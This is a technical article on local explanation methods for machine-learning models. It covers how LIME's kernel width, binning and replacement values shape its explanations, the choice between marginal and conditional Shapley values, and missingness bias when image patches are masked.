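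The outputs of decision trees and random forests are flat except at jumps. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) note in *S-LIME* that a sufficiently local explanation of such a model therefore has coefficients of zero. They call this mathematically consistent but useless, and suggest a larger width or a rule-based explanation.

### Drawing nearby or down-weighting

A method can concentrate on a neighbourhood by drawing samples there, or by drawing samples over a wide area and giving the distant ones little weight. Both approaches give the same slope with unlimited samples and no regularisation penalty, but when samples are limited, down-weighting can leave almost all of them with little influence on the fit. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each sample, measures how many samples effectively contribute. It equals the total number of samples, n, when all the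 weights are equal, and 1 when a single sample has all the weight.

Suppose a method draws 1,000 samples from a Gaussian around the case with a standard deviation of 1 for each feature, then weights them with a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 0.5. For d features, the effective sample size is about 1,000 × 0.6^d, which is 600 for one feature but only 6 for ten. A linear surrogate with ten features has eleven coefficients, so the equivalent of six samples is too few to determine them. Drawing all 1,000 samples from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.447 would target the same neighbourhood and keep the effective sample size at 1,000. Each sample also requires a query to the model, which uses energy and costs money even if the kernel gives the sample almost no weight. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) therefore uses the theory of experimental design to place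 fewer queries where they are most informative.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows that LIME's image explanations can shrink to almost nothing when the neighbourhood is too narrow. LIME divides an image into regions and makes copies of the image in which each region is switched off with probability one half. In the version the paper analyses, a copy with k regions switched off has weight exp(−k/σ²), where the width σ is 0.25 by default. With 20 regions, a typical copy loses ten and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a copy that loses only one has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only two copies in 100,000 lose one region or none. When the weights are this small, LIME's penalty on large coefficients outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero.

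GLIME builds LIME's weights into the sampling distribution, so that every copy counts equally. Tan and colleagues compared the methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, running each with ten random seeds and measuring how much the top 20 regions overlapped across seeds. At σ = 0.25, LIME's overlap was about 0.4 out of 1 even with more than 2,000 samples, while two versions of GLIME gave stable results with 200 to 400. LIME's R² was close to zero at σ = 0.25 and 0.5. Tan and colleagues also prove that a much smaller sample is enough for GLIME, but this doesn't show that LIME needs a larger one.

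Stability alone is weak evidence here. One of the two versions, GLIME-Binomial, still switches whole regions on or off, and by Tan and colleagues' formula each region stays on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). At σ = 0.25, this probability is about 0.9999999. In 2,000 copies of an image with 20 regions, the chance that any copy differs from the original is below 1%. If none differs, the copies contain no information about which region matters, even though the effective sample size is 2,000, and repeated runs could agree for that reason.

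Local sampling only helps if the method can produce copies close to the original. GLIME-Gauss does this by adding small amounts of noise to the image, and S-LIME does it by fading each region part of the way towards a blank one. Both can make the copies as close as the researcher likes. As the width shrinks, S-LIME's coefficients approach the model's gradient, whereas LIME's drop to zero. Gaudel and colleagues saw this drop to zero at σ = 0.1 with a random forest trained on wine data. They acknowledge that partial fading is impossible for text, where a word is either present or absent.

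A reported width also needs its kernel formula, because papers write the kernel differently. A setting of 2 corresponds to a Gaussian standard deviation of 1.41 in LIME's original formula, 1 in *OptiLIME*, 2 in *Green LIME* and 0.5 in AutoLIME. In AutoLIME's formula, a larger setting means a narrower neighbourhood. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the number of features too, because noise with standard deviation σ in each of D features moves a sample by about σ√D in total. This helps explain why Tan and colleagues found that explanations fitted at a given σ were most accurate over a radius larger than σ.

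### Methods that select a width

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, show how much LIME's explanations can depend on the kernel width. They trained a random forest on 80% of the German credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features, and ran LIME on the rest. They first set the kernel width to the median distance between applicants, a common rule of thumb. When they halved it, one in five coefficients changed sign. The choice of width could therefore determine whether an applicant was told that a feature counted for or against them, and neither the applicant nor the bank had any reason to prefer one width over the other.

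The experiment does not separate the possible causes. The narrower kernel describes a different region, as in the sine example, but it also lowers the effective sample size, and coefficients near zero can change sign by chance. Rerunning LIME at the original width with new samples would have shown how many signs flip without any change of width. (The next section looks at sign changes that remain even with unlimited samples.)

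OptiLIME automates the choice by searching for the largest width that meets a minimum R² set by the user. Visani and colleagues argue that widening the neighbourhood makes explanations more stable but worsens their fit, so the largest acceptable width gives the most stable explanation. They confirmed both trends on a one-feature toy model. Their argument that stability increases with width uses a regression formula that treats the scatter around the line as fixed. When the model's outputs are exact, the scatter also depends on the width, so this trend doesn't hold in general.

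One test of OptiLIME used a target R² of 0.9 and a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 features of 14,407 people. For a person of 65, one more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk, and for a person of 49 it added 0.79. OptiLIME chose a narrower neighbourhood for the younger person, so some of the gap between the two figures may come from the difference in width rather than from age.

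Gaudel and colleagues use S-LIME, which samples locally, with the width that gives the highest average R² over the test cases. With this width, S-LIME clearly outperformed LIME on smooth models. For an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, average R² was 0.84 with S-LIME and 0.55 with LIME. For a logistic regression on the COMPAS criminal-justice data, S-LIME recovered all the features the model used, while LIME recovered 52%. The two methods performed about equally on decision trees. But no single width suited every case. The best widths for three inputs to the same deep network were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range.

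*AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, by Porcari, Breschi and Formentin, presents AutoLIME, which chooses the width without a target R². For each candidate width, it fits the surrogate, divides the errors by their own typical size and adds up their Huber losses, which penalise large errors less heavily than squaring would. It picks the width with the lowest total. Because of the division, the total does not depend on the overall size of the errors. The criterion favours a line that is very close to most samples and far from a few.

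Porcari and colleagues tested AutoLIME on a neural network that predicts the motion of an unbalanced disc. AutoLIME set its kernel parameter to 0.256 where the response to the disc's angle is nearly straight and to 3.377 where it is strongly curved. The two neighbourhoods were still similar in width, because the researchers drew the samples twice as widely in the second test. Combining the kernel with the spread of the samples gives standard deviations of about 0.41 and 0.36 radians. The tests also provide little evidence about slopes. In the second test, the disc's true equation gives the angle a slope of zero at every symmetric width, so the choice of width affects only the height of the line.

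*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) makes the explanation less sensitive to the width instead of choosing a width. It averages LIME's estimate with a prior estimate, which can come from explanations of similar cases or from another interpretability method. The researchers drew 5,000 pairs of widths and measured how much the explanation changed between the two widths in each pair. BayLIME's explanations changed less than LIME's when the prior was informative, and about as much when it was not.

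In the sine example, this robustness comes from pulling both slopes towards the prior. If a prior slope of 1 has the same weight as the data, the combined slope is −0.49 at h = 0.01 and 0.80 at h = 0.2. This halves the gap between the two widths, but neither number is the average gradient over its neighbourhood. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but argue that a prior is evidence and should count unless there is reason to distrust it. That is reasonable if the prior concerns the same scale as the question, but even an accurate explanation of a wide neighbourhood is poor evidence about a narrow one.

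*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) presents LINEX, which fits surrogates to several neighbourhoods of the same case instead of relying on a single width. It tends to drop features whose gradient abruptly changes sign between neighbourhoods. This suits advice to loan applicants, since it makes little sense to tell one person to earn more and a nearly identical person to earn less. The drawback is that a feature with a strong effect at some scales could receive a score near zero.

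Amoukou and Brunel group cases in which the same features matter for accurate prediction, then report one set of scores for each group. On an artificial function that switches between two formulas, their method's top-ranked features were correct 97% of the time, compared with 53% for LIME. The function has sharp regions, so the test favours methods that look for them, but it shows that the natural edge of a neighbourhood may be a boundary in the model rather than a distance from the case.

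### Why a good fit cannot settle the scale

OptiLIME and S-LIME both use R² to choose the neighbourhood width. In the sine example, R² is nearly 1 at a width of 0.01, where the slope is −2, and again at a width of 2, where the slope is 1. It is 0.9 at widths of about 0.07 and 0.64, where the slopes are −1.4 and 1. OptiLIME's search assumes that R² only falls as the width grows. With a target of 0.9, it would have two equally good solutions here, with slopes of opposite sign.

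R² measures how closely the line matches the model only within the neighbourhood used to fit the line. As with the two lines fitted to house prices over different ranges, a high score doesn't show that the line matches the model across the region someone asked about.

In Gaudel and colleagues' experiments on models whose important features they knew, the explanation found the most important features at the width where R² peaked. They conclude that R² can guide the choice of width when the important features are unknown. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that R² can identify widths at which the method works properly. A logistic regression, for instance, uses the same features with the same signs at every width, so there is no conflict between scales. But when a feature's effect reverses with distance, several widths may work properly and give different answers.

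The researcher has to choose the width to suit the question. An owner planning to add 5 square metres needs a neighbourhood of about that size, while a developer comparing flats with villas needs a much wider one. Steering strength has to be chosen the same way. Once the width is fixed, R² shows how well a straight line fits within it. If R² is low, the researcher should keep the width and replace the line with a different description. In the sine example, the best line for changes of around 0.15 has a slope of zero and an R² of zero. A better report is that the output is lower than at zero when x is raised from zero by less than about 0.23, and higher when x is raised by more than that.

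## Checking what LIME's default settings do

Many people run LIME with its default settings. For tables of numbers, the default neighbourhood covers almost the whole range of the training data. LIME also compares ranges of a feature by default instead of estimating a slope, so its coefficients mean something different from those in the earlier examples.

### From a row of numbers to an explanation

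The Python file *lime tabular* contains the procedure. With default settings, it works as follows.

1. **Bins.** LIME cuts each feature at the quartiles of the training data, so that each of the four bins holds about a quarter of the data. It records the mean and standard deviation of the data in each bin.
2. **Samples.** It creates 5,000 rows, the first of which is the case itself. For every other row, it picks a bin for each feature at random, as often as the bin occurs in the training data. It then draws a value from a Gaussian with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
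3. **Binary features.** It sends the rows to the model and records the predictions. It then replaces each value with 1 if it lies in the same bin as the case's value, and with 0 if not.
4. **Weights.** It gives each row the weight exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where ν is the width and D² is the number of features whose bin differs from the case's.
5. **Regression.** It fits a linear formula to the ones and zeros by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients.

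LIME picks each feature's bin separately, so the rows it generates don't preserve correlations between features and can include impossible homes, such as a studio with nine rooms. The distance also depends only on whether homes fall in the same bins, not on their actual values. If the training homes range evenly from 40 to 140 square metres, the bin boundaries are 65, 90 and 115. Homes of 66 and 90 square metres then count as identical in floor area, while homes of 90 and 91 count as different.

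### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg proved what the coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. They assume that the features are continuous, the model's output is bounded, the case lies within the range of the training data, and the regression has no penalty. With p equally likely bins, the coefficient of feature j converges to

βⱼ = c^(−d) { [p²c²/(pc − 1)] E[π zⱼ f(x)] − [pc/(pc − 1)] E[π f(x)] }

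where c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) exp(−1/(2ν²))

Here d is the number of features, x is a random row, π is its weight, and zⱼ is 1 if feature j is in the case's bin and 0 otherwise. The formula looks complicated, but it rearranges to a difference between two weighted averages:

βⱼ = (average of f over rows with feature j in the case's bin) − (average of f over the other rows)

As the width grows, all the weights approach 1 and the formula becomes

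βⱼ = [p/(p − 1)] (E[f(x) | feature j in the case's bin] − E[f(x)])

which is the same difference without the weights. If the model ignores a feature, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero, as it should be.

The theorem also gives a number of samples that guarantees a close match, but it is far too large to be useful. For ten features, the default settings and a model with outputs between −1 and 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 95% probability takes about 3 × 10²⁰ samples. In practice, 5,000 can be enough. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on linear models with 10 and 20 features, and the average coefficients matched the formula.

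### What the bins do

The table applies the formula to the earlier pricing model, whose slope drops at 100 square metres.

| Floor area | Average predicted price | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 40–65 m² | €263,000 | −€219,000 |
| 65–90 m² | €388,000 | −€52,000 |
| 90–115 m² | €501,000 | +€99,000 |
| 115–140 m² | €555,000 | +€171,000 |

A 90-square-metre home gets a coefficient of −€52,000 because homes in its bin cost less on average than homes in the other three. The negative sign does not mean that extra space lowers the price. A 91-square-metre home gets +€99,000, although its predicted price is only €5,000 higher. A 66-square-metre home gets the same coefficient as the 90-square-metre home, although their predicted prices differ by €120,000.

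For any model, all cases in the same box, meaning those that share a bin on every feature, get the same explanation apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that this makes explanations stable within a box but lets them change abruptly at its edges, which may account for some of the instability other researchers have seen in LIME. It also means the surrogate can't reproduce the model's prediction for every case in a box unless the model is constant there.

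The number of bins can remove a feature from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten features, each with training values spread evenly from −10 to 10. For a case near the centre, LIME gave clearly non-zero coefficients with four bins, but all ten were close to zero with five.

For a linear model, the difference between averages reduces to

βⱼ = wⱼ × (mean of feature j in the case's bin − average of its means in the other bins)

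where wⱼ is the model's own weight for the feature. Five equal bins have means of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. A value near zero falls in the middle bin, and the other four means average (−8 − 4 + 4 + 8)/4 = 0. The coefficient is therefore wⱼ × (0 − 0) = 0, however large wⱼ is. Four equal bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. A value just above zero falls in the third bin, and the other means average (−7.5 − 2.5 + 7.5)/3 ≈ −0.83, so the coefficient is about wⱼ × (2.5 + 0.83) = 3.33wⱼ. A value just below zero gets −3.33wⱼ.

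Garreau and von Luxburg object that changing the bins should not erase a meaningful feature. Still, a zero for a central value can be defensible. SHAP scores a feature of a linear model as wⱼ times the difference between its value and its average, so it also gives zero at the exact centre. But with five bins, LIME gives zero to every value from −2 to 2, and with four bins it gives 0.1 and −0.1 large coefficients of opposite sign. Either result will mislead a reader who takes the coefficient as a measure of how strongly the model responds to the feature.

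This can also happen with an even number of bins. Waiting times, for example, often follow a roughly exponential distribution, in which the average of the values between the median and the 75th percentile equals the overall average. With its default four bins, LIME gives such a feature a coefficient near zero when it explains a linear model's prediction for any case in that range.

### How local the default is

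LIME's default width is 0.75√d in both the source code and the documentation, where d is the number of columns. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) instead gave 0.75d in *Explaining the Explainer*, their first analysis of LIME, and √(0.75d) in their later paper.

Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood* describes the effect of the neighbourhood as particularly critical for tabular data. At the default width, however, the kernel hardly restricts the neighbourhood. The table shows how much the kernel restricts it for ten features, four bins and 5,000 random rows. The effective sample sizes are calculated from the expected weights and exclude the case being explained.

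| Width | Weight of a row that shares no bin with the case | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 (0.75d) | 0.91 | 4,999 |
| 2.74 (√(0.75d)) | 0.51 | 4,957 |
| 2.37 (0.75√d, the actual default) | 0.41 | 4,923 |
| 1 | 0.007 | about 2,830 |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 |

At the default width, the effective sample size is 98% of the total, so weighting every row equally would change little. A typical row differs from the case in seven or eight of the ten features, and even a row that differs in all ten has a weight of 0.41. A row that differs in every feature has this same weight for any number of features, because the default width grows with √d. All three published formulas make the neighbourhood nearly global, so confusing them has done little harm.

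A width of 0.5 goes to the other extreme. The effective sample size of 2.5 is so low because rare rows that nearly match the case carry most of the weight. Most runs contain no row that matches the case in nine or more bins, and their effective sample size is typically nearer 20, which is still very small for estimating eleven coefficients. Including the case itself lowers the effective sample size to about 1.3, because the case has a weight of 1 while the other 4,999 rows have a combined weight of about 0.14.

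With so little weight on the random rows, the ridge penalty dominates the fit. At its default strength of 1, it shrinks the coefficients by about 0.2% at the default width and by roughly 90% or more at a width of 0.5. This explains why Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME's coefficients for a kernel regression model on the Wine dataset vanished as the width went to zero.

Garreau and von Luxburg say their theorem implies that the coefficients vanish as the width shrinks, but the theorem leaves out the penalty, and their formula for linear models does not contain the width. Without a penalty, each coefficient would approach the model's average output in the case's box minus its average output in the boxes where only that feature's bin has changed. For most models, this difference isn't zero.

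One coefficient in the Wine experiment also changed sign as the width varied. Explaining a change of sign requires an interaction between features, but not the penalty. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the weights cancel out of the formula and the width doesn't affect the unpenalised coefficients.

Suppose that, in a pricing model, having the same number of rooms as the case, rather than some other number, adds €20,000 to the price of homes in the case's floor-area bin and subtracts €10,000 in the other three bins. At a very large width, the case's floor-area bin has a quarter of the weight, so the coefficient for rooms is 0.25 × €20,000 − 0.75 × €10,000 = −€2,500, which describes homes in general. At a width of 0.5, that bin has 71% of the weight, and the coefficient is about +€11,300, which mainly describes homes similar in size to the case.

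### Wide or narrow

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, which avoid both the vanishing coefficients and the range where signs can change, and they consider the default satisfactory. Their advice makes sense for claims about the training range as a whole, such as "this model tends to predict higher prices for homes of 90 to 115 square metres than for other homes". A wide kernel uses nearly all the samples to estimate that comparison. But the comparison averages over the other features, so it may not hold for homes with the same number of rooms as the one being explained.

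In *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024) want the explanation of each feature to depend on the values of the others. One of their tests uses a rule that outputs 1 only if two features, v₁ and v₂, both exceed −1/3. If v₂ is below the threshold, changing v₁ has no effect. They trained a random forest on 400 examples of the rule and found that LIME gave v₁ similar scores on both sides of the v₂ threshold. The formula predicts this for a wide kernel, because LIME then compares values of v₁ while averaging over the whole range of v₂. Smaller kernel widths recovered the difference between the two sides.

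Bladen and colleagues propose CLIQUE, which replaces one feature of a case with values from across that feature's range, keeps the others fixed and measures how much the prediction error changes. They compared the scores that LIME, SHAP and CLIQUE gave v₁ in cases where it has no effect. They first divided each method's scores by that method's largest score. The scores' average size was 0.41 for LIME, 0.23 for SHAP and 0.01 for CLIQUE. They designed CLIQUE to give zero in such cases, and they caution that the comparison is not a general ranking of the methods.

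They saw a similar pattern in a random forest that predicts the strength of concrete. CLIQUE's average score for cement was 1.68 times as high for concrete up to 75 days old as for older concrete, while LIME's scores for the two groups differed little. The two methods need not agree, because CLIQUE measures error and LIME measures predictions. But default LIME would be unlikely to show an interaction between cement and age even if the model's predictions contained one.

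A narrow kernel suits claims such as "for this applicant, with everything else unchanged, a different income bracket would alter the prediction". Whether LIME can support such a claim depends on the number of features, because the effective sample size shrinks as features are added. With four bins and a width of 0.5, 5,000 random rows give an effective sample size of about 510 for three features and 2.5 for ten. The test with v₁ and v₂ had only three features, so its success with small widths may not carry over to larger tables. Bladen and colleagues also used ten bins and the R version of LIME, which measures distance differently by default. They note that no criterion for choosing the width is widely accepted when the true structure is unknown. For a claim about one feature, querying the model directly avoids having to choose a width.

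At either width, LIME still compares bins rather than estimating a slope. An owner who wants to know the value of one more square metre has to switch off the bins, and should also change where LIME samples. Without bins, *lime tabular* by default centres its samples on the average of the training data. The `sample_around_instance` option centres them on the case instead, but it has no effect while the bins are on.

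Even with both settings changed, the samples spread as widely as the training data. For ten features at the default width, the kernel narrows that spread by only 8%. LIME would again estimate the pricing model's slope at 90 square metres as about €3,900 per square metre instead of €5,000. To get closer to the true slope, the owner would need to draw samples near the case rather than narrow the kernel.

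## Choosing what replaces a removed input feature

LIME, SHAP and Occlusion all score a feature by removing it, but most models need a value for every column or pixel. Removing a feature therefore means replacing it, and the score measures the effect of the actual value relative to the replacement. A different replacement can change the size of the score, and even its sign, whatever the width of the neighbourhood.

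### Replacements for tables and images

The pricing model values the 90-square-metre home at €450,000. The table shows five ways to remove the home's floor area while leaving its other features unchanged. Suppose that floor areas are spread evenly from 40 to 140 square metres across all homes, and from 85 to 105 among homes with the same number of rooms as this one.

| Replacement for floor area | Average predicted price | Score for floor area |
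|---|---|---|
| zero | €0 | +€450,000 |
| a fixed baseline of 60 m² | €300,000 | +€150,000 |
| the average floor area, 90 m² | €450,000 | €0 |
| draws from all homes | €426,000 | +€24,000 |
| draws from homes with the same number of rooms | €473,000 | −€23,000 |

The last two scores have opposite signs, and both are correct, because the home's size makes it more expensive than the average home but cheaper than the average home with the same number of rooms. The first score compares it with a home that has no floor area, so the model has to extrapolate. The third score would be zero for any home of average size, no matter how strongly the price depended on size.

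Images offer the same options, with black in place of zero and grey or the dataset's mean colour in place of the average. Researchers also use random colours, noise or a blurred copy of the region. Replacing a pixel with the colour it already has changes nothing, so a black replacement gives a black dog's fur a score of zero. Blurring has the same problem wherever the colour is uniform, and it also removes less information. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blurred whole photographs and could still roughly tell what many of them showed, so a blurred region can still influence the prediction. A generative model can instead fill the region with something plausible given the rest of the image, much as the method in the last row of the table draws from homes with the same number of rooms.

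### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

*InstaSHAP* (2025) names three popular rules for filling in the features that a Shapley subset leaves out: a fixed baseline, draws from the marginal distribution and draws from the conditional distribution. Let S be the features kept, R the features removed, x the case and X a random row of data. The marginal value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

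and the conditional one is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Marginal replacement fills in the removed features with values from any row of the dataset. Conditional replacement uses only rows that match the input being explained on the features kept. SHAP's definition uses conditional replacement, but its usual approximation uses marginal replacement.

The two versions disagree most clearly when one feature duplicates another. Suppose f = x₁, so the model ignores x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁ in the data and both have mean zero.

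| Features kept | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | 0 | x₁ |
| both | x₁ | x₁ |

Marginal and conditional draws give different results only in the third row, where only x₂ is kept. Marginal draws pick x₁ independently of x₂, so the average output stays at zero. With conditional draws, keeping x₂ also fixes x₁, so the average output is x₁. The credit for x₂ is the average of what it adds to the empty subset and what it adds to x₁. This is ½(0 − 0) + ½(x₁ − x₁) = 0 with marginal draws and ½(x₁ − 0) + ½(x₁ − x₁) = x₁/2 with conditional draws. The credit therefore goes entirely to x₁ with marginal draws and is split equally with conditional draws.

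An unused feature can receive a nonzero conditional score even if it is not an exact duplicate of the feature the model uses. If the two features are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, equal variance and correlation ρ, the conditional score of the unused feature x₂ is ρx₂/2, so a correlation of 0.5 gives it a score of x₂/4.

In practice, "marginal" has two meanings. A method can take all the removed values from a single row, which preserves the correlations among them, or draw each column separately. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that this choice can change even the sum of the scores. If a model multiplies two binary features that are always equal, and each is 1 half the time, its average output is 0.5 over whole rows and 0.25 over separately drawn columns. The scores at (1, 1) must add up to the output, 1, minus that average, so they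 total 0.5 with whole rows and 0.75 with separate columns.

### Which version is right

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should be defined by the marginal value function it uses as an approximation, rather than by the conditional one. They distinguish a feature of the real object, such as a home's actual floor area, from the number typed into the model. The typed number causes the output, and a user can change it without changing the other inputs. Setting some inputs by hand is therefore an intervention in the causal sense. It leaves the remaining inputs with their usual joint distribution, so the average output is exactly the marginal value function. The argument requires no knowledge of how floor area and the number of rooms affect each other in the world. On this view, attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the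 conditional distribution more accurately make it worse.

Their main counterexample to conditional draws is a binary version of the case above, in which the ignored feature gets a non-zero score. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in a sparse linear model they trained to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten features. The model used only three of them (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but conditional draws gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model ignores a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude from such a score that the model uses it.

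A conditional score can be a sensible measure of what a feature reveals about the output but misleading about the feature's effect, even about its direction. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is f = 100x + y, and the data contain three equally common rows, (x, y) = (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the output by 1, but lowers the conditional score of y from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y = 0 occurs only alongside x = 1, so learning that y is 0 reveals that the output is at least 100.

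*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* and other papers argue for conditional draws because marginal draws can combine feature values that don't occur together in real data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou object to shuffled columns for the same reason. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, warns that a model's output at implausible combinations has little practical relevance. Such combinations can be common. For example, if two Gaussian features have a correlation of 0.9, about 35% of the points made by drawing each feature separately fall outside the region that holds 99% of the real data.

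How much this matters depends on what the model does out there. Return to the two features that are always equal, and compare f = x₁ with f = 11x₁ − 10x₂. The two models give identical predictions for every real case. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, marginal draws score the features 1 and 0 for the first model and 11 and −10 for the second. Conditional draws give ½ and ½ for both. So marginal draws detect a difference between the formulas that no real case could reveal, and conditional draws cannot detect it at all. A programmer checking the formula would want to know about the 11 and the −10. A doctor who only ever sees real patients may have no use for them. (A model's builder can also exploit its freedom to behave differently on unrealistic inputs, which a later section covers.)

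Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, where they took the correct score of feature j to be its coefficient times (xⱼ − its mean). On simulated Gaussian data and a set of 10,299 smartphone sensor readings, marginal draws came closer to these scores. This result doesn't help settle the dispute, because the formula they took as correct is itself the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

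Some objections to conditional draws concern estimation rather than the principle. The obvious way to estimate a conditional average is to use the training rows that match the case on the features kept. With continuous measurements, the case itself may be the only match. Whichever feature the method adds first then gets all the credit, so averaging over every order gives all the features equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would give body mass index and sex identical scores for this reason. Counting nearby rows as matches avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on the chosen neighbourhood width. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that the conditional distribution is usually unknown and has to be approximated. A better approximation would remove the false ties but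 would still give credit to x₂ in the duplicate-feature case, because that credit is part of the definition.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline to either kind of random draw. They prove that, for a given baseline, only one method satisfies a list of conditions, including that unused features score zero and features that play equal roles score equally. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the input being explained. If one feature is 2 more often than the other, random draws give them different scores, which Sundararajan and Najmi count as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the result makes sense, because the value farther from its average contributes more to an unusual output. Both positions are reasonable, and they differ on whether "unusual" should mean unlike the baseline or unlike the population.

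The baseline can also be chosen to suit the person receiving the explanation. For a rejected loan applicant, a lender could choose a baseline that shares the applicant's age, so that the explanation attributes the decision only to things the applicant could change. But the theorem singles out a method only after someone has chosen the baseline, and many baselines may be equally defensible. A fixed baseline also doesn't keep inputs realistic, since in an image the method mixes original pixels with baseline pixels, which might all be black.

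*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional draws should depend on the application. Marginal scores are true to the model, because only features that the model uses can receive credit, while conditional scores are true to the data, because they account for its correlations. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

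The application should determine the choice, provided that the question is specific enough. Marginal draws are right for asking whether the formula uses a column, and conditional draws for asking how much a measurement reveals about the prediction. Neither shows what would happen to a loan applicant after a pay rise. A higher income might also increase the applicant's savings, so marginal draws would miss part of the effect. Conditional draws would include every correlation between income and savings, even those that a pay rise would not produce. Predicting the effect of a pay rise requires a causal model of the applicant's finances as well as access to the lender's model.

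### Masking that shifts the predicted class

The trouble with unrealistic inputs is easy to see with images. Jain and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which needs a complete grid of pixels. As more patches were blacked out, the network's predictions drifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph full of black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the network was reacting to the replacement. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of its predictions had little to do with the original photograph. The same thing happened when the researchers removed the least important patches first, so the loss of useful information is an unlikely explanation.

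Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. They found much the same pattern when they filled the patches with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it, and larger patches also reduced it.

The bias also affects attributions. The researchers ran LIME on each image with eight different fill colours and compared the patches it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the rankings from two colours agreed barely more than random rankings would. The model and the photograph were the same each time, so most of what LIME reported in this experiment depended on the fill colour.

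One remedy is to drop patches instead of filling them in. A vision transformer turns each patch into a separate token, a vector that also records the patch's position, and can process an incomplete set of tokens. When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from such a model's input, the model usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class, and its overall mix of predicted classes stayed nearly uniform. LIME's rankings also stopped depending on the fill colour, but this was guaranteed because there was no fill, so the stable predictions are better evidence that dropping tokens works.

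Another remedy is to retrain the network on images with half of their patches missing, so that images with gaps resemble its training data. This greatly reduced the bias in ResNet-50. But the explanation then describes the retrained network, which may rely on different features from the original.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a much cheaper correction and measure the bias with a single number. Let P be the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to each class and P′ the corresponding shares for masked inputs. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

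D(P′ ‖ P) = Σ P′(class) log[ P′(class) / P(class) ]

which is zero if masking leaves the shares unchanged. Their correction, MCal, takes the model's raw class scores z and replaces them with Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's own prediction for the clean input, and they fit a separate correction for each proportion of missing features. The original model stays as it is.

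The table gives their results for chest X-rays. To give a sense of scale, the last column converts the divergence (in natural logarithms) into the share of masked images that a hypothetical model would assign to the favoured class if it split the clean images evenly between two classes.

| Treatment of missing patches | Divergence | Equivalent share, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| black, no correction | 0.170 | 78% |
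| mean colour | 0.097 | 72% |
| hidden from the transformer's attention | 0.150 | 77% |
| black, after retraining on masked images | 0.027 | 62% |
| black, with MCal | 0.009 | 57% |

MCal removed about 95% of the shift. Retraining did better on brain scans, but MCal often beat it elsewhere. A model's built-in way of handling missing inputs had worked very well for Jain and colleagues, but it barely helped here (third row), so relying on it is risky. For a tree-based model trained on a table of breast-cancer measurements, built-in support for missing values doubled the shift, from 0.102 to 0.213, while MCal reduced it to 0.00002.

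A low divergence is necessary for trustworthy scores but doesn't guarantee them, because the divergence compares only the totals for each class. If masking turned ten tumour predictions into healthy ones and ten healthy predictions into tumours, the divergence would be zero even though twenty predictions had changed. Sridhar and colleagues therefore also tested the explanations. With the correction, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest on the brain scans were better at preserving the model's original prediction on their own. But those explanations describe the model together with its correction, so a milder form of the objection to retraining applies. MCal also needs the raw class scores, which some commercial models do not provide.

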